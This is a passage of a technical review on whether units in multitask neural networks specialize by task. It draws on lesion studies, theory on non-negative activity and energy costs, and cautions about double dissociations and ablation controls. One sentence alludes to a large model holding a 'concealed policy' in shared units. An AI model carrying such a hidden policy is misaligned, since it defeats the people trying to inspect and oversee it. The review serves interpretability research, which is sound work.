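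The fixed-point equation explains why the stimulus period survived, even though the units of cluster c were silenced then too. Each unit's sum includes a term for every other unit, equal to that unit's activity times the connection weight. A lesion deletes the terms of the silenced units. If those units had activities close to 0 at a fixed point, the deleted terms were also close to 0, so the equations of the remaining units still hold and the fixed point stays where it was. If they were strongly active, the deleted terms were large, and the fixed point moves or disappears. Because training penalized activity, units with little variance in a period are probably also nearly silent in it.

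These lesions covered only eight of the network's clusters, so they are not a complete survey. However, the design did not force the network to divide up its work. Every unit could connect to every other, and training did not reward keeping steps separate.

### A network of spiking neurons

The units in these studies have smoothly varying activity, whereas real neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes. Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023), in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, tested whether the results carry over to a network of 256 artificial spiking neurons. Each neuron builds up a voltage, spikes when the voltage crosses a threshold, and then resets. A slower variable makes the neuron less responsive after much activity and helps the network bridge delays.

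The network learned 12 tasks, made up of six kinds that could each use either of two inputs. Three kinds required a choice: whether a noisy signal averaged above 0.5, whether one of two signals was above 0.5 (ignoring the other), and which of two successive pulses was larger. The other three kinds required the network to reproduce the size of an input on a cue, as soon as the input appeared, or after a delay. Training penalized neurons that fired more than 30 times a second.

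Pugavko and colleagues grouped neurons by their average firing rate in each task rather than by how much their activity varied between stimuli. This method accounts for neurons that fire steadily throughout one task, which task variance would miss. They set the outgoing weights of one cluster at a time to zero and averaged the error over 200 test trials. They also ran each cluster alone, with the connections from all other clusters cut. This tests whether a cluster is enough to perform a task, which removing the cluster cannot show.

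The results were less clear-cut than in the earlier networks. Some tasks depended heavily on one cluster, as reproducing the first input after a delay did on cluster 13. Other tasks depended on several clusters. For example, performance at reproducing the first input on a cue dropped about equally whichever cluster was removed. The same task could also depend on different clusters for its two inputs.

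Removing cluster 1 did the most damage in 11 of the 12 tasks, and on its own it performed satisfactorily compared with the other clusters. Pugavko and colleagues concluded that it contains the neurons with the most mixed selectivity. Their account of the remaining task, reproducing the second input as soon as it appears, is inconsistent. They name cluster 1 as the most influential cluster for this task, but later list the task as the only one where it was not.

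If removing a cluster impairs almost every task, the cluster may perform a step common to all of them, or it may simply be large. The 2017 study of the "away" units used random lesions to address the second possibility, and the same comparison would help to interpret cluster 1. In either case, a single network can contain both fairly specialized clusters and one that nearly every task depends on.

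The penalty on firing also affected how the network was organized. Without it, about half of the neurons in a network of 600 stayed silent. The active ones split by stage of the trial, with one group firing mainly during the stimulus and another mainly during the response. This split was almost the same in all 12 tasks, so there was hardly any division by task.

### Steps shared by several tasks

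Most clusters in these experiments served a step shared by several tasks, and few served one whole task. In the table of six lesions, for example, the delayed decision task with modality 1 needs cluster g for its input and clusters a and b for its memory, but these clusters also serve other tasks. Yang and colleagues likewise concluded from their own lesions that training had produced units for shared processes rather than for individual tasks.

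Two experiments without lesions support this reading. In one, Yang and colleagues gave a trained network a combination of rule inputs it had never received in training. They set the rule inputs for "away" and delayed "toward" to +1 and the one for immediate "toward" to −1. Subtracting the immediate task from the delayed one should leave only the delay, and adding "away" should then give the delayed "away" task. The network performed that task well, even though the rule input for delayed "away" was off. It failed with several other combinations of related rules.

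In the other experiment, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except the "away" memory task and then froze all the existing weights. The networks learned the missing task by adjusting only the weights from one new rule input. Networks that had first learned just two tasks, an "away" task with a visible stimulus and the "toward" memory task, learned it about as quickly as those that had learned all the others. Networks with no earlier "away" task learned it much more slowly or not at all. Training the new rule input worked well when the network had already learned both reversal and memory, but poorly when it had not learned reversal.

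Three task periods in the 15-task network were exceptions. Each formed its own cluster because its pattern of active units did not closely resemble that of any other period. One was the period in which the network must respond away from a stimulus as soon as it appears. The other two came from matching tasks, in which the network must respond immediately if a second stimulus has the same angle as the first, or if it has the opposite angle. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that these computations are too different from the rest for the network to reuse a motif. Mostly the same periods were also distinct in networks with other settings.

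The learning experiments also suggest that the matching tasks have units of their own. A network that could adjust only a new rule input learned both tasks less well than one that could change all its weights. In the 2019 study, combining rule inputs also failed for matching by angle. The evidence is less clear for the immediate "away" task, because networks learned it easily by either method. None of the six lesions targeted these three periods, so the evidence so far that they have their own units comes only from activity patterns and learning.

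## Why do some networks give tasks their own units while others share them?

The clusters in the lesion studies came mostly from networks with softplus units. To find out how much clustering depends on such design choices, Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks on the same 20 tasks, one for every combination of five settings. They used four activation functions: softplus, ReLU, tanh and rectified tanh, which replaces tanh's negative values with zero. The architecture was either the standard recurrent network described earlier or a gated network, in which extra learned signals control how fast each unit's activity changes and how strongly it affects other units. The other three settings were the method of choosing the initial weights (two options), the strength of a penalty on the weights (four) and the strength of a penalty on activity (four).

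The activation function mattered most. More than 80% of the softplus and ReLU networks had more than five clusters. About 80% of the tanh and rectified-tanh networks had two, the minimum, so they may have had no real groups. The pairs of tasks whose FTV distributions took five different shapes in softplus networks typically gave a single narrow peak in tanh networks, meaning that most units varied about equally in both tasks.

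None of the standard networks with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the results for those two functions come only from gated networks. This gap probably doesn't explain the difference, because architecture had much less effect among the softplus and ReLU networks.

The four functions differ in two ways that could affect clustering. Softplus, ReLU and rectified tanh have a floor at zero, while tanh and rectified tanh have a ceiling at 1. Rectified tanh, which has both, behaved like tanh, so Yang and colleagues linked clustering to the absence of a ceiling but left the reason open. Driscoll and colleagues linked it to the floor, because they found that clusters of units carried out the dynamical motifs when the activation function allowed only positive activity. The sweep suggests that a floor alone is not enough to produce clusters. Clustering may also miss how tanh networks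 separate tasks, since *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* found that they do so along directions that match no single unit.

### What it costs to mix two variables in one unit

A mathematical theory explains why a floor on activity should matter. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) showed that keeping activity from going negative and penalizing energy use, measured as the average squared activity, can together push each unit to respond to a single variable. Both constraints come from biology, since neurons cannot fire at negative rates and every spike uses energy, but artificial networks can have them too, through ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to show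 which data favour separate units.

Take two variables, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that each average zero and are uncorrelated. A network can put both into a mixed unit, *z*, or give each its own unit, *z′* and *z″*:

$$z = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + b$$

$$z' = w_1 s_1 + b', \qquad z'' = w_2 s_2 + b''$$

Each variable is sometimes negative, so each unit needs a bias that keeps its activity at or above zero. A larger bias than necessary would waste energy. The best bias therefore exactly cancels the lowest value that the rest of the sum can reach:

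$$b = -\min(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2), \qquad b' = -\min(w_1 s_1), \qquad b'' = -\min(w_2 s_2)$$

The mixed unit's average squared activity is

$$w_1^2 \langle s_1^2 \rangle + w_2^2 \langle s_2^2 \rangle + b^2$$

The products of different terms drop out because the variables average zero and are uncorrelated. The two separate units together have the same first two terms, plus *b′*² + *b″*². Mixing therefore saves energy only if

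$$b^2 < b'^2 + b''^2$$

Suppose both weights are 1 and the data consist of the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The sum of the variables can fall to −2, so the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, while each separate unit needs a bias of 1. Separate units are better here because 2² is greater than 1² + 1². If the points are instead (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the sum never falls below −1, so the mixed unit and each separate unit all need a bias of 1. Mixing is then better because 1² is less than 1² + 1².

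A single mixed unit cannot represent both variables, because (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give the same sum, so a second unit has to represent the difference. Dividing the sum and the difference by √2 gives the mixed pair the same total variance as the separate pair and does not change the result of the comparison. For the first set of points, the total energy is 6 for the mixed pair and 4 for the separate pair. For the second set, it is 2 for the mixed pair and 3 for the separate pair.

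The variables are uncorrelated in both sets, but the results differ because the sets contain different combinations of values. In the first set, both variables can be at their lowest values at the same time, and a mixed unit has to allow for that worst case. In the second set, whenever one variable is at an extreme, the other is at 0. Dorrell and colleagues call variables range independent if the range of one stays the same whatever the value of the other.

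Whittington and colleagues proved a special case, in which the variables are fully independent and each ranges from −*a* to *a* with variance σ². They fixed the total variance of all the units at *C*, so that the network could not save energy by going silent. The lowest possible energy for a given set of weights is then

$$\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right) C + a^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|$$

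where *M*ⱼₖ is the weight from variable *k* to unit *j*. The first term is the same for every choice of weights. The second adds a cost for every unit that has nonzero weights from two different variables, and it disappears only if no unit does.

Dorrell and colleagues proved a result for any finite dataset, whether or not its variables are independent, but only for linear autoencoders. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from its units' activity, and in a linear one each unit is a weighted sum plus a bias, with no activation function. The researchers construct an ellipse from the lowest value of each variable and the correlations between variables, then stretch an imaginary rubber band around the data points. If the ellipse fits inside the band, the most efficient network gives each unit one variable. Otherwise, at least some of its units are mixed. In the two worked examples, the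 ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The first set of points makes a square that contains the circle, while the second makes a diamond that cuts through it.

Because the condition depends on the outline of the data, a single point can determine whether units are separate or mixed. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset for which the best network had separate units, then removed one point and got mixed units instead. The result is this sensitive partly because they assumed that the network reproduces its input perfectly, so it must allow for every combination, however rare. When they let the network give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very improbable points.

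### Tests in nonlinear and recurrent networks

Linear autoencoders are far simpler than the networks in the sweep, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds more widely. In one experiment, a ReLU network received images with a single bright pixel. It had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and which of nine positions the pixel had within that region ("what"). With penalties on activity and weights, the hidden units split into "what" units and "where" units if all combinations occurred. Removing combinations at the corners of the range, such as low "what" with low "where", made the units increasingly mixed, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not, even though this changed the data more drastically. Correlations that left every combination possible also caused less mixing than removing corners did. Without the penalties, the units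 did not separate even when "what" and "where" were independent.

For recurrent networks, Dorrell and colleagues used pairs of waves. With cos *t* and cos 2*t*, the second is at −1 only when the first is at 0, so the two never reach their lowest values together and a mixed unit needs only a small bias. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every combination of values, and the theory predicts separate units. Dorrell and colleagues proved both results for linear recurrent networks and observed the same pattern in recurrent networks of ReLU units. They also found separate units for ratios such as 2:3, because enough of the combinations in which both waves are at or near an extreme still occur.

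Dorrell and colleagues also used networks to examine a disagreement between two studies of rodents. Both studies recorded grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. One found that the cells still encoded only position when the experimenters introduced rewards, while the other found that their firing patterns warped toward the rewards. Rewards sometimes appeared at random places in the first study but stayed in fixed places for a whole day in the second. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to track both their own position and their displacement from a reward, and varied the share of rooms with fixed rewards. The networks used separate units for the two variables until every room had fixed rewards, at which point some units encoded both. A minority of unusual situations can therefore be enough to keep two variables in separate units.

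A later correction by Whittington and colleagues limits the theory. Their second theorem, for networks that receive only mixtures of the underlying variables, did not require each unit to be a linear function of those variables, and they showed that it is false without this requirement. Their counterexample uses pairs of rectified units, which need no bias to avoid negative activity. One unit in each pair carries a signal when it is positive, and the other carries its size when it is negative. With two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, they gave one pair the sum and another pair the difference, each divided by √2. This mixed code had an energy of 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code.

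If one rectified pair carries the first variable and the other carries the second, the energy is the average of *s*₁² + *s*₂², which is again 2/3. So in this example, energy no longer favours either separating or mixing the variables. ReLU networks can form such pairs, and the evidence that variables separate in these networks comes from experiments rather than from the theorem.

Whittington and colleagues cite the division of units in multitask networks as a case where non-negative activity mattered, but a multitask network performs only one task per trial. Suppose that *s*₁ matters only in task A and *s*₂ only in task B, and that each is 0 while the other task runs. The data then look like the diamond in the second worked example, for which the inequality favours mixing. In a softplus network, however, a rule input can silence a unit so that its bias adds energy only during its own task,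 an option the linear theorem leaves out. In the example, two such dedicated units have an average total energy of 2, the same as one shared unit active in both tasks. If both tasks drive the same output, energy alone doesn't favour either arrangement.

The sweep's results do not fit the theory neatly. Changing the strength of the activity penalty, even to zero, had little effect on the number of clusters, and rectified tanh rarely produced clusters even though it has the required floor. The theory is well supported as an account of which variables separate in networks with a floor and energy penalties, but it explains at most part of why softplus and ReLU networks give tasks different units.

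### Learning tasks one after another

The networks in the sweep trained on all the tasks mixed together. Animals usually learn such tasks one at a time, so Yang and colleagues also trained networks on seven of the tasks in stages, with 400,000 trials for each task. The two simple decision tasks shared a stage, as did the two in which the networks must ignore one modality. These networks used ReLU units, and the researchers made the decision tasks easier by increasing the differences between stimuli tenfold.

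Ordinary training on a new task can overwrite weights that an old task needs, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues used a continual-learning method that adds a penalty to the error:

$$L_{\text{cont}} = c \sum_k \Omega_k \,(\theta_k - \tilde{\theta}_k)^2$$

Here θₖ is the current value of a weight, θ̃ₖ is its value at the end of the previous task, and *c* sets the penalty's overall strength. Ωₖ measures the weight's importance, based on how much its earlier changes helped to reduce the error. The penalty for changing a weight is larger the more it mattered for old tasks, so weights that mattered little can change freely. Networks trained this way retained their early tasks much better but took much longer to learn the two hard decisions.

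The method also changed how those two decisions shared units. Without protection, the FTV distribution had the same three peaks as before, but with it, most units fell in the shared middle peak and only a few at the ends. Both sets of networks learned the tasks in the same order, so the difference came from protecting the old weights. Networks in which only some of the weights could change gave a similar result. When training cannot freely rewire a network, it presumably has to build new tasks largely from the units' existing responses.

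Yang and colleagues compared these networks with recordings from monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of a display. The recordings came from the frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements, and their FTV distribution had one broad peak near the middle, more like that of the networks with protected weights. Yang and colleagues suggested that adult brains balance new learning against old memories and so may not develop the most efficient circuit for a new task, even after months of training. On this view, specialized circuits suit computations that many behaviours share, and in brains they arise more through evolution and development than through adult learning.

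The resemblance is suggestive, but a central hump can have other causes. Noise pulls a neuron's FTV toward 0. A neuron with true variances of 0.4 and 0 has an FTV of 1, but if noise adds 0.2 to each variance, the FTV falls to 0.5. Unmeasured variables can also make neurons look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded only one object. When they analyzed the units as if they knew of only two objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to both of the known ones. Still, Marschall et al. (2026) note that in animals, individual neurons often take part in several distinct tasks, with some exceptions.

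In *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on one task, on several at once, or on several introduced incrementally. Incremental training produced the most modular networks. Modularity here describes which units connect strongly to each other. It does not directly measure which tasks a unit serves, so this finding need not contradict the result for protected weights.

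An earlier short paper from the same project shows what such a score measures. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, divided units into communities and computed

$$Q = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i,j} \left[ A_{ij} - \frac{k_i^{\text{in}} k_j^{\text{out}}}{m} \right] \delta(c_i, c_j)$$

*A*ᵢⱼ is the absolute weight of the connection between units *i* and *j*, *m* is the sum of all these weights, and the *k*'s are the total weights coming into *i* and going out of *j*. The last factor is 1 if the two units are in the same community and 0 if not. *Q* is therefore the share of the total weight that lies within communities, minus the share expected by chance. A network could have a high *Q* even if every community was used in every task, so a network can have more modular wiring and still share more units.

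Wu and Gu also found that networks became more modular when they gained connections gradually during training. They compared networks of 84 units that had 800 connections from the start with networks that began with none and gained 10 after every 500 batches until they reached 800. The result held whether they placed connections at random, favoured short distances or combined the two rules.

### Sparsity and wiring costs

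A penalty on weights can lead a network to use fewer connections. The two common penalties are L1, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2, which adds up their squares. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.01 but the L2 penalty by only 0.0001, so L1 keeps pushing small weights all the way to zero. L2 also favors spreading work across several weights, because two weights of 0.5 add half as much to the L2 penalty as one weight of 1, whereas they add the same amount to the L1 penalty.

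Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested these penalties in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units to calculate five results from two binary numbers, *a* and *b*: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). After training, they set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each of the five outputs changed. They combined these effects into a score, *M*, in which important weights count more. A weight that matters for only one calculation contributes 1, one that matters equally for two contributes 0.375, and one that matters equally for all five contributes 0.

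Without a penalty, the median *M* was 0.278 for the weights into the first hidden layer, 0.375 for the second and 0.277 for the third. A moderate L1 penalty, of strength 1, raised the second and third values to 0.440 and 0.481. At strength 5, the third layer's value rose from 0.516 early in training to 0.883 at the end, so its important weights mostly served a single calculation. Doubling the penalty to 10 did not raise that layer's final value further (0.874). The first layer stayed comparatively unspecialized throughout. An L2 penalty of strength 5 gave lower scores than L1 in the deeper layers.

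Shi and colleagues also kept only the most important weights for one calculation and silenced the other weights. With the L1 penalty, the resulting subnetworks performed their own calculation almost as well as the full network but did worse on the other calculations. Without a penalty, the subnetworks retained less of the full network's performance on their own calculation.

The design of the task may explain part of the increase with depth. The network produced all five results at once, each through its own set of output units, so a hidden unit close to the output could easily come to serve just one result. In Yang and colleagues' recurrent networks, every task used the same ring of output units. The score also applies to weights, and a single unit's weights could serve different calculations. These differences may explain why the weight penalties in the 256-network sweep, which were also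 L1, had so little effect on the number of clusters.

Sparsity alone does not seem to be enough to separate variables. Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks on mixtures of six independent variables and found that sparsity constraints did not give the variables separate units. Non-negative activity combined with penalties on activity and weights did, and dropping any one of the three left the units mixed. Shi and colleagues used ReLU units in their networks, so their experiments show what sparsity adds when activity is already non-negative. The two studies' findings on depth do agree. When the inputs were a nonlinear function of the variables, Whittington and colleagues found mixed units in the early layers and separate ones in the later layers. They argue that the early layers have to undo the nonlinearity before units can represent single variables.

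Brains face an additional constraint, because long connections take up space and material. *Growing Brains* (2023) imitates this constraint with brain-inspired modular training, which gives every unit a position in space, penalizes long connections, and swaps the positions of units when necessary. The study applied this method to recurrent networks that learned the 20 tasks from Yang and colleagues, then grouped the units by task variance. Units in the same cluster ended up much closer together than in a control with shuffled positions. Networks with an L1 penalty or no penalty were no different from the shuffled control. The penalty on long connections also gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of connections.

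This result is about where the clusters are. An ordinary network can have clusters scattered across arbitrary positions. *Growing Brains* likewise distinguishes functional modularity, which depends on what units do, from anatomical modularity, which depends on where they are and how they connect. The 20 tasks are also a weak test of wiring, since a network can solve them even if each hidden unit connects only to itself.

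Groups of specialized units can form without any wiring cost. Johnston and Fusi (2024) found that they emerged in artificial networks whose response to an input had to depend on context, but only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers can describe it. This is possibly because a high-dimensional input may already contain many combinations of context and stimulus that a network can read out directly, while a network with a low-dimensional input has to create them itself. The inputs in the 20-task networks were also low-dimensional, with a few angles and strengths plus a separate rule.

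### Networks with capacity to spare

The evidence suggests that a shortage of units is not why networks share them between tasks. Yang and colleagues got similar results with networks of 128 to 512 units, and the much larger, noise-free networks that Driscoll and colleagues trained still shared motifs between the two memory tasks.

Limited capacity can even increase modularity. Wu and Gu trained networks of 64, 32, 25 and 16 units on different numbers of tasks. More tasks led to more modular wiring in the two smaller sizes, although these networks also performed worse. The number of tasks had no clear effect on wiring in the two larger sizes, which could handle many tasks. The 2026 study by Wu and colleagues likewise found that training on several tasks increased modularity most when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource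 constraints* (2021) reports a similar effect on what a network's parts do, rather than how they connect. The parts specialized mainly when resources were tight, and only if the environment had features that the network could meaningfully separate. Their specialization also changed over time, depending on when information flowed between them and how much could pass.

These results are compatible with those from the large networks. Tight limits may force a network to organize its few connections efficiently, but a network without those limits can still benefit from sharing. Two tasks that require remembering an angle can train the same ring attractor, so the network has to learn it only once. Having spare units does not push training toward building a second copy, so a large model would not necessarily develop separate units for a concealed policy either.

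## When does a lesion show that units are dedicated to one task?

Units are dedicated to a task only if no other task depends on them, and an experimenter can check this only for the tasks in the test. A lesion that ruins one task and spares another therefore doesn't rule out that an untested task also depends on the silenced units. Psychologists debated whether such results show specialization long before anyone lesioned an artificial network. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the debate to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed why damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber asked whether this ability also depends on other areas, and whether the temporal lobes serve anything besides sight. On the second question, he could compare sight with touch but had no evidence about hearing.

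### Fragile tasks and opposite deficits

A lesion can ruin the harder of two tasks and spare the easier one even when both use the same units. Similarly, walking and running both use the knee, but running demands more of it, so a person with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024, *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*).

Training can also make one task more fragile than another. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) trained small networks on patterns that differed in regularity and frequency, then removed connections. The patterns the networks learned first were generally the last to fail. This could matter for the 20-task networks, because Yang and colleagues presented two of the decision tasks five times as often as the others.

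Teuber's remedy was to look for a second lesion with the opposite effect. Davies gives an example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient called HM could repeat a short list of digits but could not form new long-term memories. HM's case fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The theory could not explain KF, because damage to short-term memory should have blocked learning too.

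Even opposite deficits can come from a single set of units if one lesion is larger. Suppose two tasks share 100 units. Accuracy in task A stays high until most of the units are gone and then collapses, while accuracy in task B falls by one percentage point per lost unit. A lesion of 40 units might leave accuracy at 95% in A and 60% in B, and a lesion of 80 units might leave 5% in A and 20% in B. Each lesion hurts a different task more, but the larger lesion hurts both tasks more than the smaller one does. To exclude this explanation, the experimenter has to compare the two lesions on each task separately. Accuracy in A must be higher after the first lesion, and accuracy in B must be higher after the second. The lesions of groups 1 and 2 in the 2019 study pass this test.

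### Plaut's counterexample

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes a double dissociation between reading concrete words and reading abstract words in a network with no separate parts for the two tasks. Plaut and Tim Shallice had built the network in 1993 to derive the meanings of 40 written words and then pronounce them. Connections from the letter units, through a hidden layer, gave a first approximation of a word's meaning. The semantic units, each of which stood for one feature of meaning, then exchanged signals with "clean-up" units that refined the approximation. Concrete words had more features, so training built stronger attractors for them.

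Removing 20% of the connections from the letter units to the hidden layer severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units impaired its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. Brain damage can produce either pattern. Bullinaria cites one patient who read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, and another who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

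Concrete and abstract words both used all the connections, so neither lesion removed a part dedicated to one kind of word. The network can reach the right meaning of a concrete word from a poor first approximation because the word has a strong attractor. Abstract words get less help from the clean-up units and depend more on an accurate first approximation. Removing the clean-up units takes away the step that concrete words rely on most.

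Bullinaria thinks the dispute is largely about the word "module", since the two sets of connections do different jobs and the two kinds of word need those jobs to different degrees. On this reading, the double dissociation revealed a real division in the network, but between steps rather than between kinds of word.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network, in which 51 letter units connect directly to 113 semantic units, which also connect to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each network, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Removing connections among the semantic units almost always hurt concrete words more. Removing connections between letter units and semantic units usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite pattern. Those copies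 had lost the same number of connections from the same set, so the difference came from which connections were removed. Malharin and colleagues counted a larger error on one kind of word as a deficit even if both kinds suffered, which is a weaker standard than requiring the damage to ruin one task and spare another.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) argues that double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. If enough random lesions hit one system, a few will impair task A unusually badly and a few will impair task B unusually badly. A researcher who reports only these extreme cases will seem to have found two systems.

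### Replication and mechanism

Davies replies that a double dissociation is evidence for separate parts, not proof, and only if separate parts are the best available explanation. A counterexample like Plaut's therefore adds a competing explanation but doesn't make the evidence worthless. Further evidence can then favour one explanation over the other.

If the same planned lesion does the same selective damage in many networks with different starting weights, chance is an unlikely explanation. But replication does not rule out an explanation like Plaut's, because the average effects of the two lesions in that network were systematic and largely recurred in the simpler network. To rule it out, researchers need to know what the removed units do during the task that survives. Yang and colleagues had this evidence for the "away" units, which are almost inactive during other tasks. In Plaut's network,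 both sets of connections remained in use for every word.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed that even a perfectly repeatable lesion can mislead researchers about whether a unit is dedicated to one task. They simulated a simple computer chip from the 1970s and disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Some lesions stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, even though the transistors carry out basic operations, such as addition, that any program can use. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* similarly concludes from a simple electrical system that double dissociations typically won't reveal modules even in a system that has them.

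### Controls for a lesion study

A selective failure can have several causes besides dedicated units, and different controls test for them.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Silence random sets of the same size, from the same layer if there are layers | Losing any units in that number would do the same harm |
| Silence the least selective units | Selectivity has nothing to do with the damage |
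| Repeat the lesion at several sizes | The result reflects one severity of damage, at which one task happens to be more fragile |
| Test on inputs that played no part in choosing the units | The units were selective only for quirks of the original inputs |
| Replace activity with its mean instead of zero | The failure comes from an abnormal level of activity, not from lost information |

Removing one random set of units for comparison is not enough, especially in a small network. Bullinaria found that single units in small networks can contribute so much to an output that random damage produces convincing double dissociations in either direction. These disappeared only in networks with tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needed at minimum.

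The replacement value matters because other units may have adapted to a unit's usual activity. Suppose a unit's activity stays between 4.8 and 5.2, and a ReLU unit that takes it as input has a bias of −4.5. Replacing the activity with its mean, 5, leaves the second unit at 0.5, near its normal level. Replacing it with 0 makes the second unit output 0.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. If a unit's activity is *a*(*x*) for one statement and *a*(*x′*) for its partner, replacing it with a value *v* gives a dose of

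$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

Suppose a unit's activity is 6 for a true statement and 2 for a false one. A dose of 1 changes nothing, a dose of 0 removes the difference by setting the activity to 4 for both statements, and a dose of −1 swaps the two values. Setting the activity to 0 during the true statement is a dose of −2, which moves the unit further toward "false" than the false statement does. During the false statement, setting it to 0 is a dose of 2, which exaggerates the correct signal.

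Zero is a more natural replacement value in the softplus networks described earlier, where many units are already close to zero when their tasks are off. To use the mean instead, the experimenter must decide what to average over. The unit from the earlier example stays at 1 during one task and at 0 during the other 19. Replacing its activity with its mean within each task changes nothing, because the two are equal. Using its mean over all 20 tasks, which is 0.05, removes the signal.

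### Groups found from connections and correlations

The clusters in the recurrent networks were based on the units' activity in different tasks. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether units that are strongly connected or correlated also form specialized groups. They treated each image-classification network as a graph and set the strength of the link between two units to either the absolute weight of their connection or the squared rank correlation of their activities. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, they counted each filter's whole output as one unit.

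A method called spectral clustering then divided the graph so that links were strong within clusters and weak between them. It approximately minimizes

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \overline{X_i})}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

where *W* is the total strength of the links between cluster *X*ᵢ and the rest of the graph, and vol adds up the strengths of all the links at each of the cluster's units. Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for the largest. They clustered either the whole network or one layer at a time, which made four methods in all. If a cluster spanned several layers, they split it by layer, and they compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

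They measured a group's importance by setting its incoming and outgoing weights to zero and recording how much accuracy on test images fell. They also tested coherence, meaning whether a group's units respond to related things. One test measured the difference between the largest and smallest drops in accuracy across image classes. Another used optimization to create an image that excited the group as strongly as possible. They reasoned that one image can strongly excite all the units only if they respond to related features. A third test checked whether the network confidently assigned that image to one class.

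Each group received a percentile, *p*, for its rank among the random groups. A group that beat all 19 scored 0.025. Hod and colleagues combined the percentiles into a Fisher statistic:

$$F = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Groups no different from random ones would give about 0.98, and higher values mean that unusually many groups ranked near the top. A separate effect measure is the average of 2*x*/(*x* + *μ*), where *x* is each group's score and *μ* is the random groups' mean. It exceeds 1 if the typical group scores above that mean. The table gives the range over the four methods.

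| Network and images | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Range over classes: effect | Response to created image: Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.65–0.70 | 1.21–1.36 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.53–0.64 | 1.02–1.10 |
| VGG, small photographs in ten classes | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.41–0.70 | 1.00–2.67 |
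| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.79–0.88 | 1.72–1.90 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet photographs | – | – | – | 1.87–2.23 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet photographs | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.96–0.98 | – |

The Fisher statistics for importance are all above 0.98, yet the effect measure is below 1 in 13 of the 20 cases. This can happen because the Fisher statistic gives most weight to the highest-ranking groups. If one group is more important than all the random groups it is compared with and another is less important than all of them, *F* is about 1.86, although the two are unremarkable on average. The clustering therefore found some unusually important groups, but the typical group was often no more important than a random one.

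Units in the same group generally responded to similar features, but they did not consistently serve the same classes. Lesions of the clustered groups affected the classes more evenly than random lesions did, which is compatible with groups that perform steps shared by many classes. In a separate demonstration, networks saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum. Almost all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one side of the image, a division that could not be found from the class labels alone.

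Units that duplicate one another could also look like an important, coherent group. Dropout, which silences random units during training, and a penalty on squared weights both encourage this redundancy, so Hod and colleagues trained VGG networks without either. The effect measure for importance rose under all four methods, in one case from 0.68 to 1.03, while the Fisher statistic rose under two and fell under the other two. Duplicates therefore do not seem to account for the whole result. Hod and colleagues recommend the method for finding groups worth closer study, since it does not identify what a group does.

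### Redundancy and self-repair

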